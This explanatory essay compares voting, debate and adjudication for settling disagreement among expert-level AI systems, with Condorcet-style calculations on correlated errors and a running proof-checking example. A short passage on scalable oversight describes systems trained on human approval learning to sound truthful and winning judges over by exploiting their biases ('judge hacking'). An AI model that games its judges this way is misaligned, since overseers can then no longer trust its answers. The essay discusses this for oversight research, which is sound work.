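# How to settle disagreement among expert-level AI systems: voting, debate and adjudication compared

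## The problem and the three procedures

The strongest AI systems now match or exceed human experts on some professional examinations, and people have begun to ask several of them the same hard question. The answers often conflict. Whoever has to act on them can count the answers (voting), let the systems argue (debate), or refer the decision to a person, another system or an outside check (adjudication). These procedures can give opposite verdicts on the same answers, and if the question is new, nobody can look up which verdict is right.

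Suppose a mathematician receives a twenty-page proof of a new theorem and wants to build on it. She asks seven AI systems whether the proof is valid. Five call it valid, while the other two call it flawed and point to the same lemma. None of her colleagues knows the subject well enough to tell immediately which answer is right, and a specialist would need weeks.

A panel (the set of systems, or of repeated runs of one system, that answer the same question) can split like this even when nothing has gone wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a panel of competent members who err independently will have at least two votes on each side. Their formula gives about 15% for seven members who are each right 90% of the time, and about 42% for seven who are each right 80% of the time. But real systems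 tend to miss the same questions, so five votes for "valid" may be much weaker evidence than five independent opinions.

### Counting, arguing and deciding

In a majority vote, the systems answer separately, a program extracts each final answer, and the answer with more than half of the votes wins. If the question has many possible answers and none gets more than half, the most frequent one wins by plurality. Ballots can also record more than a single choice. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, had Llama 3 models rank the candidate answers, approve as many as they liked, or divide 25 points among them. Approval voting ended without a decision in 59% of cases because the models tended to approve everything.

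Someone who worries more about accepting a false claim than rejecting a true one can require more than a majority. A k-of-n rule accepts a claim only if at least k of the n panel members accept it. Five votes out of seven are enough under a two-thirds rule but not under unanimity, so the mathematician's verdict depends on the threshold she picks. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared AI judges that grade AI-written proofs and found that unanimity gave better precision (the share of accepted proofs that are correct), while a majority gave better recall (the share of correct proofs that the panel accepts). Neither rule was best overall. Precision probably matters most to someone about to build on a theorem.

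Whatever the threshold, a vote ignores the reasons behind the answers. The two dissenters have named the lemma they object to, but their objection counts only as two votes. Whether the lemma is false doesn't depend on how many systems failed to notice a problem with it.

Debate keeps the reasons in play. Researchers use the word for two procedures that work quite differently.

In cooperative debate, panel members read one another's answers and revise their own. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual form. Several copies of a language model first answer alone. A program then pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asks for an updated response. This repeats for a few rounds, until the copies agree or a vote decides the answer. In one example, a school problem, two copies had to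 count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy reached 225 by trial and error, and the other gave the correct answer, 595. After reading the other solution, the first copy adopted the correct number of rubies but got the emeralds wrong and answered 560. In the next round it answered 595.

Du and colleagues also saw panels in which every member started out wrong and the group still finished right, which no vote on the opening answers could achieve. But they found the models fairly agreeable, and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. This is an early hint of the main worry about debate, that models may give in to each other too easily. In the proof case, the five may read the objection and see the gap, or the two may read five confident approvals and drop a correct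 objection. The panel ends up unanimous either way, so an outsider can't tell from its agreement which of the two happened.

Adversarial debate has no such drift towards agreement, because neither side may change its mind. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a game:

1. Two systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
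4. A judge, in their proposal a human, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, so each does best by exposing the other's mistakes.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One system proposes Alaska, the other Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to decide only the last point still in dispute, rather than weigh every argument for either place. If the first system switches to Hawaii, it loses, because the switch concedes that Bali is better than Alaska. In the proof case, one system would defend "valid" and the other "flawed", and the dispute might narrow to a single line of the lemma, which the mathematician may well be able to check even though she cannot check all twenty pages.

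All this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, a claim that Irving and colleagues state openly and leave to experiment. They also meant the game mainly as a way to train systems. Once training has made honesty the winning strategy, a system can state its answer without a debate. Many later experiments instead hold debates between already trained models and test whether the judge decides better afterwards, which is closer to what the mathematician needs.

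In adjudication, a human expert, an AI judge or an external check settles the disagreement. A human expert would read the proof and the objection, work through the lemma, and then rule. An AI judge does the same in minutes for very little money. An external check doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of the proof. Someone translates the proof into a formal language, and a program such as Lean accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules. A human still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended theorem. Adversarial debate also ends with a judge, but that judge rules on arguments that two advocates have prepared, while an adjudicator may examine the matter from scratch. Good adjudicators are slow or expensive, so people often reserve them for cases where a cheaper procedure leaves doubt. Passing such a case to a more expensive judge is called escalation.

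Commercial products already combine some of these steps. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes Council, a mode of the company's research assistant. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full report on the same question, and a separate judge model then summarises where the two agree, where they diverge and what each adds. According to Microsoft's support page, the user keeps both reports and chooses between them or combines them, so the user rather than the judge settles the disagreement. The post gives benchmark scores for a related feature, in which one model reviews another's draft, but none for Council.

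### Why the systems disagree

Which procedure makes sense depends on where the disagreement comes from. Part of it is random variation between runs. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same system may call the proof valid in one run and flawed in the next. People are inconsistent too. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotators (people who label texts for language research), cites a finding that annotators give inconsistent responses around a quarter of the time. Repeated voting is a natural way to reduce this kind of variation.

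Systems can also differ in information or method. For example, one may have seen a counterexample to a similar lemma, another may have tested the lemma on small cases, and the rest may have read the proof line by line and noticed no problems. More votes will not help if most of the panel lacks the decisive fact. Xu and Jurgens raise the same objection to majority labels on complex tasks, where the experts may be in the minority. An exchange of reasons or a judge who examines the evidence could help in such cases.

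Models can also disagree because a question has more than one reasonable reading. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had people classify texts on which ten language models had either agreed or split. Disagreement among the people rose from 0.24 on the texts that divided the models least to 0.38 on those that divided them most, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from the texts. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of how models sort public comments by stance and theme, concludes that if the models spread a comment over three or four themes, it is probably making several arguments at once, and no single label fits it. Unclear instructions can cause disagreement too, and *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) lists them as a separate source.

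Finally, systems may apply different values or standards. Two medical systems can agree on every probability and still differ on whether a small chance of cure is worth a harsh treatment. This happens even in mathematics. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge marked several machine-written proofs as incomplete because they left out the case of cubes. The propositions concerned only squares, but the judge had taken as its standard a human reference proof that went further. Two mathematically trained experts who co-wrote the study overruled the judge.

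Experimenters score a procedure by comparing its verdicts with the ground truth, the correct answer that they know and the panel does not. This works when systems disagree because of random variation or differences in information or method, since the question still has one right answer. It fails for ambiguous questions, because the answer key covers only one reading and a system that correctly answers another is marked wrong. Where values or standards clash, no answer key can be written until somebody chooses a standard. A vote will still produce a winner in such cases, but only by showing which reading or standard is most popular in the panel. Sasahara and colleagues therefore limit their analysis to questions that have a ground truth.

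The disagreement over the proof may be partly about fact, if the dissenters doubt that the lemma follows from what comes before it, and partly about standards, if they object to the proof skipping a routine step. The mathematician could easily find out by asking the two dissenters whether the lemma is false or merely under-explained, and she should do so before counting any votes.

### What expert-level ability changes

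Adjudication was the easy option while AI systems were plainly weaker than specialists, because a competent person could look at the conflicting answers and see which one was wrong. Such a person is now harder to find. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on 3,076 medical questions, and the strongest exceeded the human-expert baseline on two of the four question sets. "Expert-level" describes performance on this kind of exam better than it describes medical practice, since the models' mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when they had to answer without seeing the multiple-choice options. Still, on exam questions like these, a doctor who overrules the best model may well make things worse.

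So the judge may know less than the parties. Irving and colleagues foresaw that an answer might contain a flaw too subtle for a human to detect unaided. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems that may know more than they do.

The errors may also become more persuasive. Developers commonly train models on human approval, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that if the humans cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training rewards sounding truthful. A system may then win a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's biases and blind spots instead of by being right, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) calls judge hacking. The system need not intend this, because repeatedly selecting proofs that look right also favors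 flawed proofs that look right.

Replacing the human with an AI judge does not remove the difficulty. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how well AI judges grade university-level proofs, includes an abstract algebra problem that asks for a proof of a false statement. Human evaluators noticed and gave the submissions zero, but the AI judges rewarded solutions that used made-up mathematics to reach the required conclusion. On another faulty problem, a solver gave a valid counterexample and an AI judge deducted marks because the question had asked for a proof. At least one of those judges, DeepSeek-V3, is an old model, and newer ones may do better. But the mistake is a problem for the proof case, where the judge has to decide whether a convincing text proves something true.

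Voting avoids this problem because counting five votes doesn't require understanding the answers. But an error plausible enough to mislead one system may mislead the other four for the same reason.

### Consultancy and the two yardsticks

Testing whether adversarial debate helps a judge requires a comparison without an opposing debater. Michael and colleagues introduced the usual one, consultancy, in which the judge talks with a single expert who has been assigned the right or the wrong answer to defend, with equal chance. The consultant may write twice as much per round as each debater, so that the judge sees the same amount of argument either way. In the proof case, the mathematician would question one system that argues for either "valid" or "flawed", and she would not know whether it had been assigned the right answer.

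This is a deliberately harsh baseline. Michael and colleagues describe it as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, and concede that a real assistant may be right more than half the time. So if debate beats consultancy, that shows that an opponent protects the judge against an expert who may be defending a falsehood, but not that debate beats asking one good system and believing it.

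For that we need the first yardstick, accuracy against the best single system, which is stricter than it sounds. Nananukul and Kejriwal also took a majority vote over twelve of their models. The vote scored 88.0% and cost 10.2 times as much as the best single model, which scored 88.3%. In the vote's defence, they could name the best model because they had the answer key. The mathematician has no key for her theorem, so she can only go by how the seven systems did on earlier proofs. If that record is thin, a vote at least spares her from relying entirely on the wrong one.

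The other yardstick is accuracy at equal cost. Debate uses far more computation than a single answer, and extra computation helps even without any exchange, since one can spend it on more independent answers and take a vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the fair comparison. If K systems debate for T rounds, counting the opening answers as a round, and each reads only its peers' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as

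$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

independent answers, where r is the share of tokens in one independent answer that the model writes rather than reads. Let the seven systems read one another's reports and revise once, and suppose that prompt and report are equally long, so that r is one half. The debate then costs as much as 35 independent answers. Beating a vote of seven would be no great achievement at that price.

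Whether debate appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a study of 23 small models, debate beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics, 6.6 on a broad knowledge test and 5.7 on common-sense questions. Debate had no advantage on any of the three over a vote among nine independent answers, and it lost to the vote by 2.3 points on the common-sense questions. Nine answers take as many calls as a debate among three systems over three rounds, but by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula such a debate uses more tokens, so the comparison if anything favored debate.

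Sajjadi Mohammadabadi rightly interprets wins and losses in such comparisons differently. If a debate fails to beat a vote that used less compute, the arguing did not help on those questions, but a win does not yet show that the arguing helped. In nine published studies from the same audit, multi-agent systems beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons that also had a result for a vote or similar sampled baseline. In 53 of those comparisons, the multi-agent system only matched that baseline or did worse.

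## What mathematics says about voting

Voting uses the fewest resources of the three procedures and has the oldest theory. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about the reliability of juries. The theorem explains why five votes out of seven look like strong evidence that the mathematician's proof is valid, but later work on its assumptions explains why those votes may be much weaker evidence.

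### Condorcet's jury theorem

Take a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every voter is right with the same probability p, that p is above one half, and that the voters err independently, so that learning of one voter's mistake tells you nothing about the others. If n voters take part and n is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n=\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

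Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every k that makes a majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the modern form of the result, that P rises and approaches 1 as the panel grows.

Suppose seven systems are each right 80% of the time. Exactly four are right in 11.5% of cases, five in 27.5%, six in 36.7% and all seven in 21.0%. These add up to 96.7%, the share of cases in which the majority is right, so voting cuts the error rate from 20% to 3.3%.

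That figure applies before anyone has seen the panel's votes. The mathematician has seen a 5–2 split and wants to know how likely the proof is to be valid. If the proof is valid, the probability that these particular five approve and these two object is 0.8⁵ × 0.2². If it is flawed, the probability is 0.2⁵ × 0.8². The first probability is 64 times the second. So if she initially thought the proof was equally likely to be valid or flawed, the odds that it is valid are now 64 to 1, a probability of about 98.5%.

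Only the margin matters in this calculation. Each approval multiplies the odds by 4 and each objection divides them by 4, so a 5–2 vote gives the same odds as a 3–0 vote. A 4–3 vote leaves odds of 4 to 1, no better than asking one system. Sasahara and colleagues give a similar case with fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% when the vote is 8–6.

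The odds also depend on what she believed at the start and on which systems dissent. If only one in four of the proofs she receives is valid, the same 5–2 vote leaves odds of about 21 to 1. A system that is right 95% of the time shifts the odds by a factor of 19, so its single objection outweighs two approvals from systems that are right 80% of the time (4 × 4 = 16). Weighting votes by accuracy is better than a plain head count when the systems have track records on similar questions, but it is risky when the weights are guesses.

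The assumption that p is above one half is easy to overlook, because a system that is good on average can still do badly on a particular kind of question. If the seven systems are right only 40% of the time on proofs of this kind, their majority is right 29% of the time, and adding more such systems lowers that figure. This problem can't be detected from the votes alone. The political theorist Robert Goodin points out that if a large electorate splits 60–40, the average voter must be right either 60% or 40% of the time. He argues that narrowing the accuracy to two values is useful, but that somebody still has to decide which is correct. For a new theorem, there may be no good way to decide.

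### More than two answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote can succeed even if most voters are wrong. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to plurality voting. If each voter is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one, the correct answer is the most likely winner, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. For example, a large group of voters who are each right 35% of the time can reliably choose the correct answer from five options, provided that their errors are spread fairly evenly over the four wrong ones.

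But "likeliest winner" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, especially for small panels. List and Goodin calculated how often the correct answer would win outright:

| Probability of choosing each option (correct one first) | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 26.8% | 35.8% | 48.9% |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 41.0% | 69.2% | 96.5% |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 66.4% | 98.7% | about 100% |

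Nobody has 101 different expert-level systems to ask. Running one system 101 times is easy, but then all the votes come from the same system. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) analyzes this case. For a fixed question, the runs are independent draws from the same distribution of answers, so as their number grows, the plurality settles on the answer the system gives most often, right or wrong. Voting removes the random variation between runs, but if the most frequent answer is wrong, adding runs makes it more likely to win.

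Fortuna and Bertalanič tested voting on thirteen small models, most of which had to answer before writing out any reasoning. On school mathematics, a single run was right 34.3% of the time, and a vote among five runs was right 34.1% of the time. Yet on 54.4% of the questions at least one of thirty runs was right, so the correct answer was often available but voting did not select it. Newer models that reason before they answer are right far more often on such questions, but voting among many runs still fails on any question where a model's most frequent answer is wrong.

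### Errors the systems share

Independence is the assumption that real panels are most likely to violate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters who have no influence on one another can still go wrong together, because the same misleading evidence, the same method or the same concepts affect them all. AI systems that never see each other's answers are therefore not necessarily independent. The shared cause of their errors may be overlapping training data or a common ancestor model. If the disputed lemma closely resembles a well-known true one, each of the seven systems may be inclined to accept it, even if none copies another.

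The theorem's independence assumption is more plausible if questions are sorted into kinds and independence is assumed only within each kind. On questions with a misleading lemma, for example, the systems might err independently of each other at some higher rate. But the theorem then requires voters to be right more than half the time on every kind of question, and on misleading questions they tend to be wrong. The encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension, because the more common causes one takes into account to make independence plausible, the less plausible it becomes that the voters are always competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a theorem with weaker assumptions and the more modest conclusion that large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

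Differences in difficulty between questions can alone make a majority vote much less accurate. Sasahara and colleagues compared two sets of questions on which fourteen advisers have the same average accuracy, 70%. If every question is equally hard, the majority is right 93.8% of the time. If the advisers are right 51% of the time on half the questions and 89% on the other half, the majority is right only 76.5% of the time, even though the advisers err independently within each question. A benchmark average is therefore a weak guide to how well a vote among the systems will do.

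To put a number on shared error we need a model of it. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use one that is standard in the study of credit risk, where many borrowers may default at once. In its simplest form, each system's performance on a question depends on a score

$$Z_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,W+\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\varepsilon_i$$

The shared component W takes the same value for every system, and a high value means the question tends to mislead all of them. The private component εᵢ differs from system to system. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. System i answers correctly if its score falls below the cutoff Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This cutoff ensures that each system is right with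 probability p. The latent correlation ρ runs from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (the systems are always right or wrong together).

Now let the panel grow without limit. The private components average out, but W does not, because it moves all the votes in the same direction. Once W has taken some value w, each system is right with probability

$$q(w)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{\rho}\,w}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

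and an infinitely large majority is right if q(w) is above one half. This happens when w is below Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

which is greater than zero whenever ρ is. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.84 and dividing by √0.6 gives 1.09, so the error floor is about 14%. A single system is wrong 20% of the time. An unlimited supply of advisers would remove less than a third of the errors.

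A latent correlation of 0.6 is close to the average that Li and Hai measured between models from different families, so it is not a pessimistic choice. Across the middle 90% of their measured values, the error floor for systems that are right 80% of the time ranges from about 4% to 18%.

The floor also depends strongly on how hard the question is. With ρ still at 0.6, if the systems are right 95% of the time, the floor is 1.7%, and voting can remove about two-thirds of the errors. If they are right 60% of the time, the floor is 37%, barely below the 40% error rate of one system. Voting therefore helps least on the questions that are hardest for the panel. An expert-level panel may have a low floor on examination questions and a high one on open research problems, and nobody can measure p or ρ on a problem with no known answer.

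Shared error also changes how much evidence each vote split provides. The last column below comes from numerically integrating Li and Hai's formula for seven systems with p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, starting from even odds. These figures do not appear in their paper.

| Vote | Chance that the majority is right, independent errors | Chance that the majority is right, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 80% | 57% |
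| 5–2 | 98.5% | 71% |
| 6–1 | 99.9% | 84% |
| 7–0 | 99.99% | 95% |
| Before seeing the votes | 96.7% | 84.6% |

The mathematician's 5–2 vote no longer makes the answer nearly certain, and she should not build on it. It is now weaker evidence than a single system's answer, which would be right 80% of the time. She has more information than one answer would give her, but it includes two objections, which suggest that the question is of the misleading kind. If only one in four of the proofs she receives is valid, a 5–2 vote for "valid" leaves a 45% chance that the proof is valid, so she should bet against the majority.

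### How many votes a panel is worth

People often summarize all this in one number, the effective number of votes. For N panel members it is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

The formula for the effective panel size, N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), comes from survey statistics. If each member scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the variance of the panel's average score is proportional to 1/N when the members are independent. If each pair of members has correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times as large, so the average varies as much as that of an independent panel of N_eff members.

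This ρ is the vote correlation, meaning the correlation between one member being right and another being right. It differs from the latent correlation of the one-factor model, although both usually go by the same letter. In the running example, a latent correlation of 0.6 produces a vote correlation of about 0.37, because reducing a continuous score to right or wrong weakens the correlation. Seven votes then count as 7/(1 + 6 × 0.37), or about 2.2 independent votes. Using 0.6 in the formula by mistake would give 1.5. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, about 2.7 votes here, however large the panel.

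Fortuna and Bertalanič show that the correlation between repeated runs of one system equals the variance of the system's accuracy across questions, divided by p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is its average accuracy. If a system is always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, the correlation is 1, and a thousand runs count as only one vote. If it is right in 80% of runs on every question, the correlation is 0, and each run counts as a separate vote.

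The effective number is a useful warning, but it does not reliably predict how often the majority will be right. Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel in which all three members are right together 50% of the time, exactly two are right 30% of the time, and none is right 20% of the time. Each member is right 70% of the time and the correlation between members is about 0.52, so the three votes count as roughly 1.5 independent votes. Yet the majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more often than the majority of three independent members with the same accuracy (78.4%). This panel benefits because the other two members always outvote a member who errs alone. A single average correlation can hide the pattern of shared errors, which affects how often the majority is right.

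### Where to set the threshold

A k-of-n rule lets the user require more or fewer approvals than a majority. The right number depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It makes sense to require more approvals for a theorem, because wasting a year on a false one is worse than putting a true one aside for a month. Someone collecting ideas for a research seminar can require fewer, because a bad idea wastes only a few minutes, while a good one that is missed may never come up again.

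Li and Hai combine the costs with the starting odds in a single number:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{probability of a bad case}\times\text{cost of accepting it}}{\text{probability of a good case}\times\text{cost of rejecting it}}$$

The user should accept a case if the number of approvals it receives is at least κ times as likely for a good case as for a bad one. The factor κ is larger when a false acceptance does more harm, and Li and Hai prove that the best threshold for the number of approvals never falls as κ rises.

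Suppose valid and flawed proofs are equally common and accepting a flawed one is ten times as bad as rejecting a valid one, so κ is 10. If the seven systems err independently, five approvals are 64 times as likely for a valid proof as for a flawed one, while four are only 4 times as likely. The best threshold is therefore five, and the mathematician accepts the proof. With a latent correlation of 0.6, the ratios (again from numerical integration) are 1.3 for four approvals, 2.5 for five, 5.3 for six and 20 for seven, so she should accept only if all seven approve. If κ is 50, five approvals are still enough under independence, but under correlation even seven are too few, and she should send the proof to a specialist whatever the vote.

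Strict voting rules protect much less against flawed proofs when the systems share errors. If errors were independent, all seven systems would approve a flawed proof about once in 78,000 cases. In the correlated example, they do so about once in 40. Correlated systems also agree more often on valid proofs, which partly compensates: unanimity passes about half of them, against 21% under independence. But people usually choose unanimity to keep flawed proofs out, and it does that far less well than multiplying the individual error rates suggests.

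Li and Hai tested the approach on the votes of 28 language models that approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to school mathematics problems, short programs and answers to trick questions. They estimated accuracies and correlations on half of the items and chose thresholds for the other half. A plain majority had an average loss of 60.25, where loss is the sum of missed good cases and weighted false acceptances. Setting the threshold according to these error weights, while assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for the correlations lowered it to 50.77 and changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases.

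Most of the gain therefore came from accounting for costs, which needs no theory of correlation. The correlations mattered more for predicting how well a given rule would do. Predicted losses closely matched actual losses when the model included the correlations (an R² of 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match). R² was 0.906 with a single shared factor and 0.840 when assuming independence. The one-factor model in the worked examples is therefore a fair approximation for these panels.

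These results come from short questions that the models answered with one word, and without extended reasoning where the provider allowed it to be switched off. More importantly, Li and Hai had the correct answers to half of the items and used them to fit their model. The mathematician can do something similar only if she has a stock of earlier proofs that specialists have checked and the new proof resembles them.

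### What to make of a split, and of unanimity

A large panel can be expected to split even when nothing has gone wrong. The formula of Sasahara and colleagues counts a panel as split when each side has at least two votes. By that formula, twenty independent systems that are each right 90% of the time split in about 61% of cases, although their majority is right in more than 99.999%. Each system is wrong on one question in ten, so with twenty systems, two or more will often be wrong on the same question.

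Adding advisers makes the majority more reliable but also makes splits more common. With weaker advisers, a split eventually becomes at least as likely as a correct majority. This happens once the panel reaches fourteen if each adviser is right 70% of the time, and six if each is right 60% of the time. It never happens if each is right at least 80% of the time. A panel can be split and still have a correct majority, so a user who discards every split answer will discard many correct ones.

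The same formula gives a rough check for shared errors. If a panel splits much less often than independent systems of the same accuracy would, its members are probably making the same mistakes. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, fourteen independent advisers who were each right 70% of the time split on 95% of questions. The share fell to 82.5% when the latent correlation between advisers was 0.2, and to 63% when it was 0.5. But a mix of easy and hard questions can also reduce the number of splits, and unequal accuracies can raise or lower it. One would have to correct for both before attributing infrequent splits to shared errors, and the correction normally requires questions with known answers.

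Agreement is harder to interpret than disagreement because a panel looks the same whether it is unanimously right or unanimously wrong. If fourteen advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they will all be wrong on about one question in twenty million, which is rare enough to ignore. In the simulations, this rose to about one in 2,000 at a latent correlation of 0.2 and about one in 66 at 0.5.

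Beyond a certain point, more agreement can be a reason for less confidence, which researchers call the paradox of unanimity. Suppose that one question in a hundred contains a trap that leads every system to the same wrong answer, and that on all other questions the systems err independently 20% of the time. If five systems agree, they are right with a probability of about 97%. If ten agree, this falls to 91%, and if twenty agree, to 53%, because twenty independent systems would all be right only about once in 87 questions, which is nearly as rare as a trap. If nineteen agree and one dissents, the question cannot be a trap, since a trap would have misled the dissenter too, and the nineteen are almost certainly right.

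The extreme figures assume that unanimity is rare on ordinary questions. If half of all questions are so easy that no system ever misses them, twenty matching answers are again right about 98% of the time. Unanimity is therefore reassuring on a textbook exercise, where honest agreement is expected. But when twenty systems immediately agree that a difficult new proof is valid, their verdict deserves a second look, at least if they usually disagree about proofs of that difficulty.

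Li and Hai reach a similar result without a trap. Their model lets the correlation differ between good and bad cases, and it may well be higher on bad ones, where a convincing flaw can fool the whole panel. In their example, each of nine panel members approves 75% of good cases and 25% of bad ones. If the correlation is sufficiently higher on bad cases, nine approvals are weaker evidence of quality than eight. A simple threshold cannot account for this, because any threshold that accepts eight approvals also accepts nine. Correcting for it would mean measuring how the panel behaves on flawed proofs, which again requires a collection of flawed proofs that somebody else has caught.

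### Voting on the parts of an argument

All of this concerns a single verdict. A proof consists of many steps, though, and it makes a difference whether the panel votes on the steps or on the whole. Let P be the claim that the disputed lemma is true, and Q the claim that the theorem follows from the lemma. The proof works only if both hold. Three systems vote as follows:

| | P: the lemma is true | Q: the theorem follows from it | P and Q: the proof is valid |
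|---|---|---|---|
| System A | yes | yes | yes |
| System B | yes | no | no |
| System C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each system is consistent, but the majority contradicts itself by accepting the lemma, accepting that the theorem follows, and rejecting the proof. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have analysed this problem, known as the discursive dilemma. It can occur whenever a panel votes on logically connected propositions and, unlike the difficulties above, does not depend on accuracy or shared errors.

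One way to avoid this contradiction is a stricter threshold. A rule that accepts a proposition only when more than two-thirds of the panel do cannot accept P, Q and the claim that the proof is invalid. If it accepted all three, fewer than a third of the members would have rejected any one of them, so at least one member would have accepted all three, which no consistent system does. Five votes out of seven meet this threshold. However, some propositions will get no verdict, because neither they nor their negations reach it.

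The other solution is to vote at only one level. The panel can vote on the whole proof and ignore the votes on its parts, or it can vote on the parts and accept the proof if every part passes. The two methods can give very different results for a long argument. For example, a valid proof with ten lemmas might go to seven independent systems, each of which judges any single lemma correctly 90% of the time. A system approves the whole proof only if it approves all ten lemmas, which happens 35% of the time, so a majority of the seven approves it in only about 20% of cases. If the panel votes lemma by lemma, each true lemma passes 99.7% of the time, and all ten pass in about 97% of cases. Under the same method, a proof with one false lemma is accepted less than 0.3% of the time.

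On these assumptions, voting by lemma is clearly better, and it also shows where the systems disagree. But it can produce a verdict that no member of the panel holds. If three systems each reject a different one of three lemmas, every lemma passes by two votes to one, and the panel accepts a proof that all three systems reject. The panel is right to accept it if the three objections were random errors, which voting is good at removing, but wrong if any of the objections was correct.

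The mathematician should ask all seven systems about the disputed lemma on its own, because a system that read twenty pages quickly may judge one paragraph better. If the lemma misleads them all, the new vote will repeat the old one's error, and she would then need somebody to examine the objection itself.

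## What mathematics says about debate

Debate is meant to provide that examination, because the systems exchange reasons as well as verdicts. The mathematical results on cooperative debate are mostly discouraging, while those on adversarial debate are very promising but depend on strong assumptions. Much of the contrast arises because in some models a system only registers that others disagree, while in others somebody can check the reasons.

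### Cooperative debate as counting

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) model each system's belief as a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a tally with one number for each possible answer. A system with a tally of 4 for "valid" and 1 for "flawed" will answer "valid" with probability 4/5. In each round, every system draws an answer at random in proportion to its tally, reads the panel's answers (including its own), and adds one to the matching number in its tally for each answer it reads.

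Let A be the total of a system's tally, p the share of it on the correct answer, and m the number of answers the system reads. If all systems start with the same tally and everyone reads everyone, each answer is correct with probability p. On average, then, pm of the m answers go to the correct side, which already had pA. The expected new belief is

$$\frac{pA+pm}{A+m}=p$$

so it equals the old one. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

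Suppose the proof is in fact valid and all seven systems start with 4 on "valid" and 1 on "flawed", so that each is right 80% of the time. After one round their tallies add up to 12:

| Systems whose first answer is correct | How often this happens | Belief in the correct answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21.0% | 91.7% |
| 6 | 36.7% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 11.5% | 66.7% |
| 3 or fewer | 3.3% | 57.1% on average |

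A single debate can change everyone's mind. All seven become less confident after a 5–2 split and more confident after a unanimous round. But the average of their beliefs, weighted by how often each row occurs, is exactly 80%.

The final vote does a little worse than that average suggests. A majority of the first answers is right 96.7% of the time, as in Condorcet's calculation, but a majority of the second answers is right only 94.2% of the time (a figure that follows from the model but is not given in the paper). The second answers are drawn at random from beliefs that contain only the starting tally and the first answers, so they contain no new information, and the drawing adds noise.

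The theorem assumes that the systems each system reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. This can fail if some systems read only their neighbors, or if the panel mixes stronger and weaker systems. Suppose two systems have tallies of ten, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 50%. After they read each other's answers once, the stronger is right 86.7% of the time on average and the weaker 53.3%. Choi and colleagues show that the panel's average belief still stays constant if the tallies are equally large and everyone reads everyone. The weaker members then gain what the best member loses, so debate gives a worse result to anyone who could have asked the best member alone.

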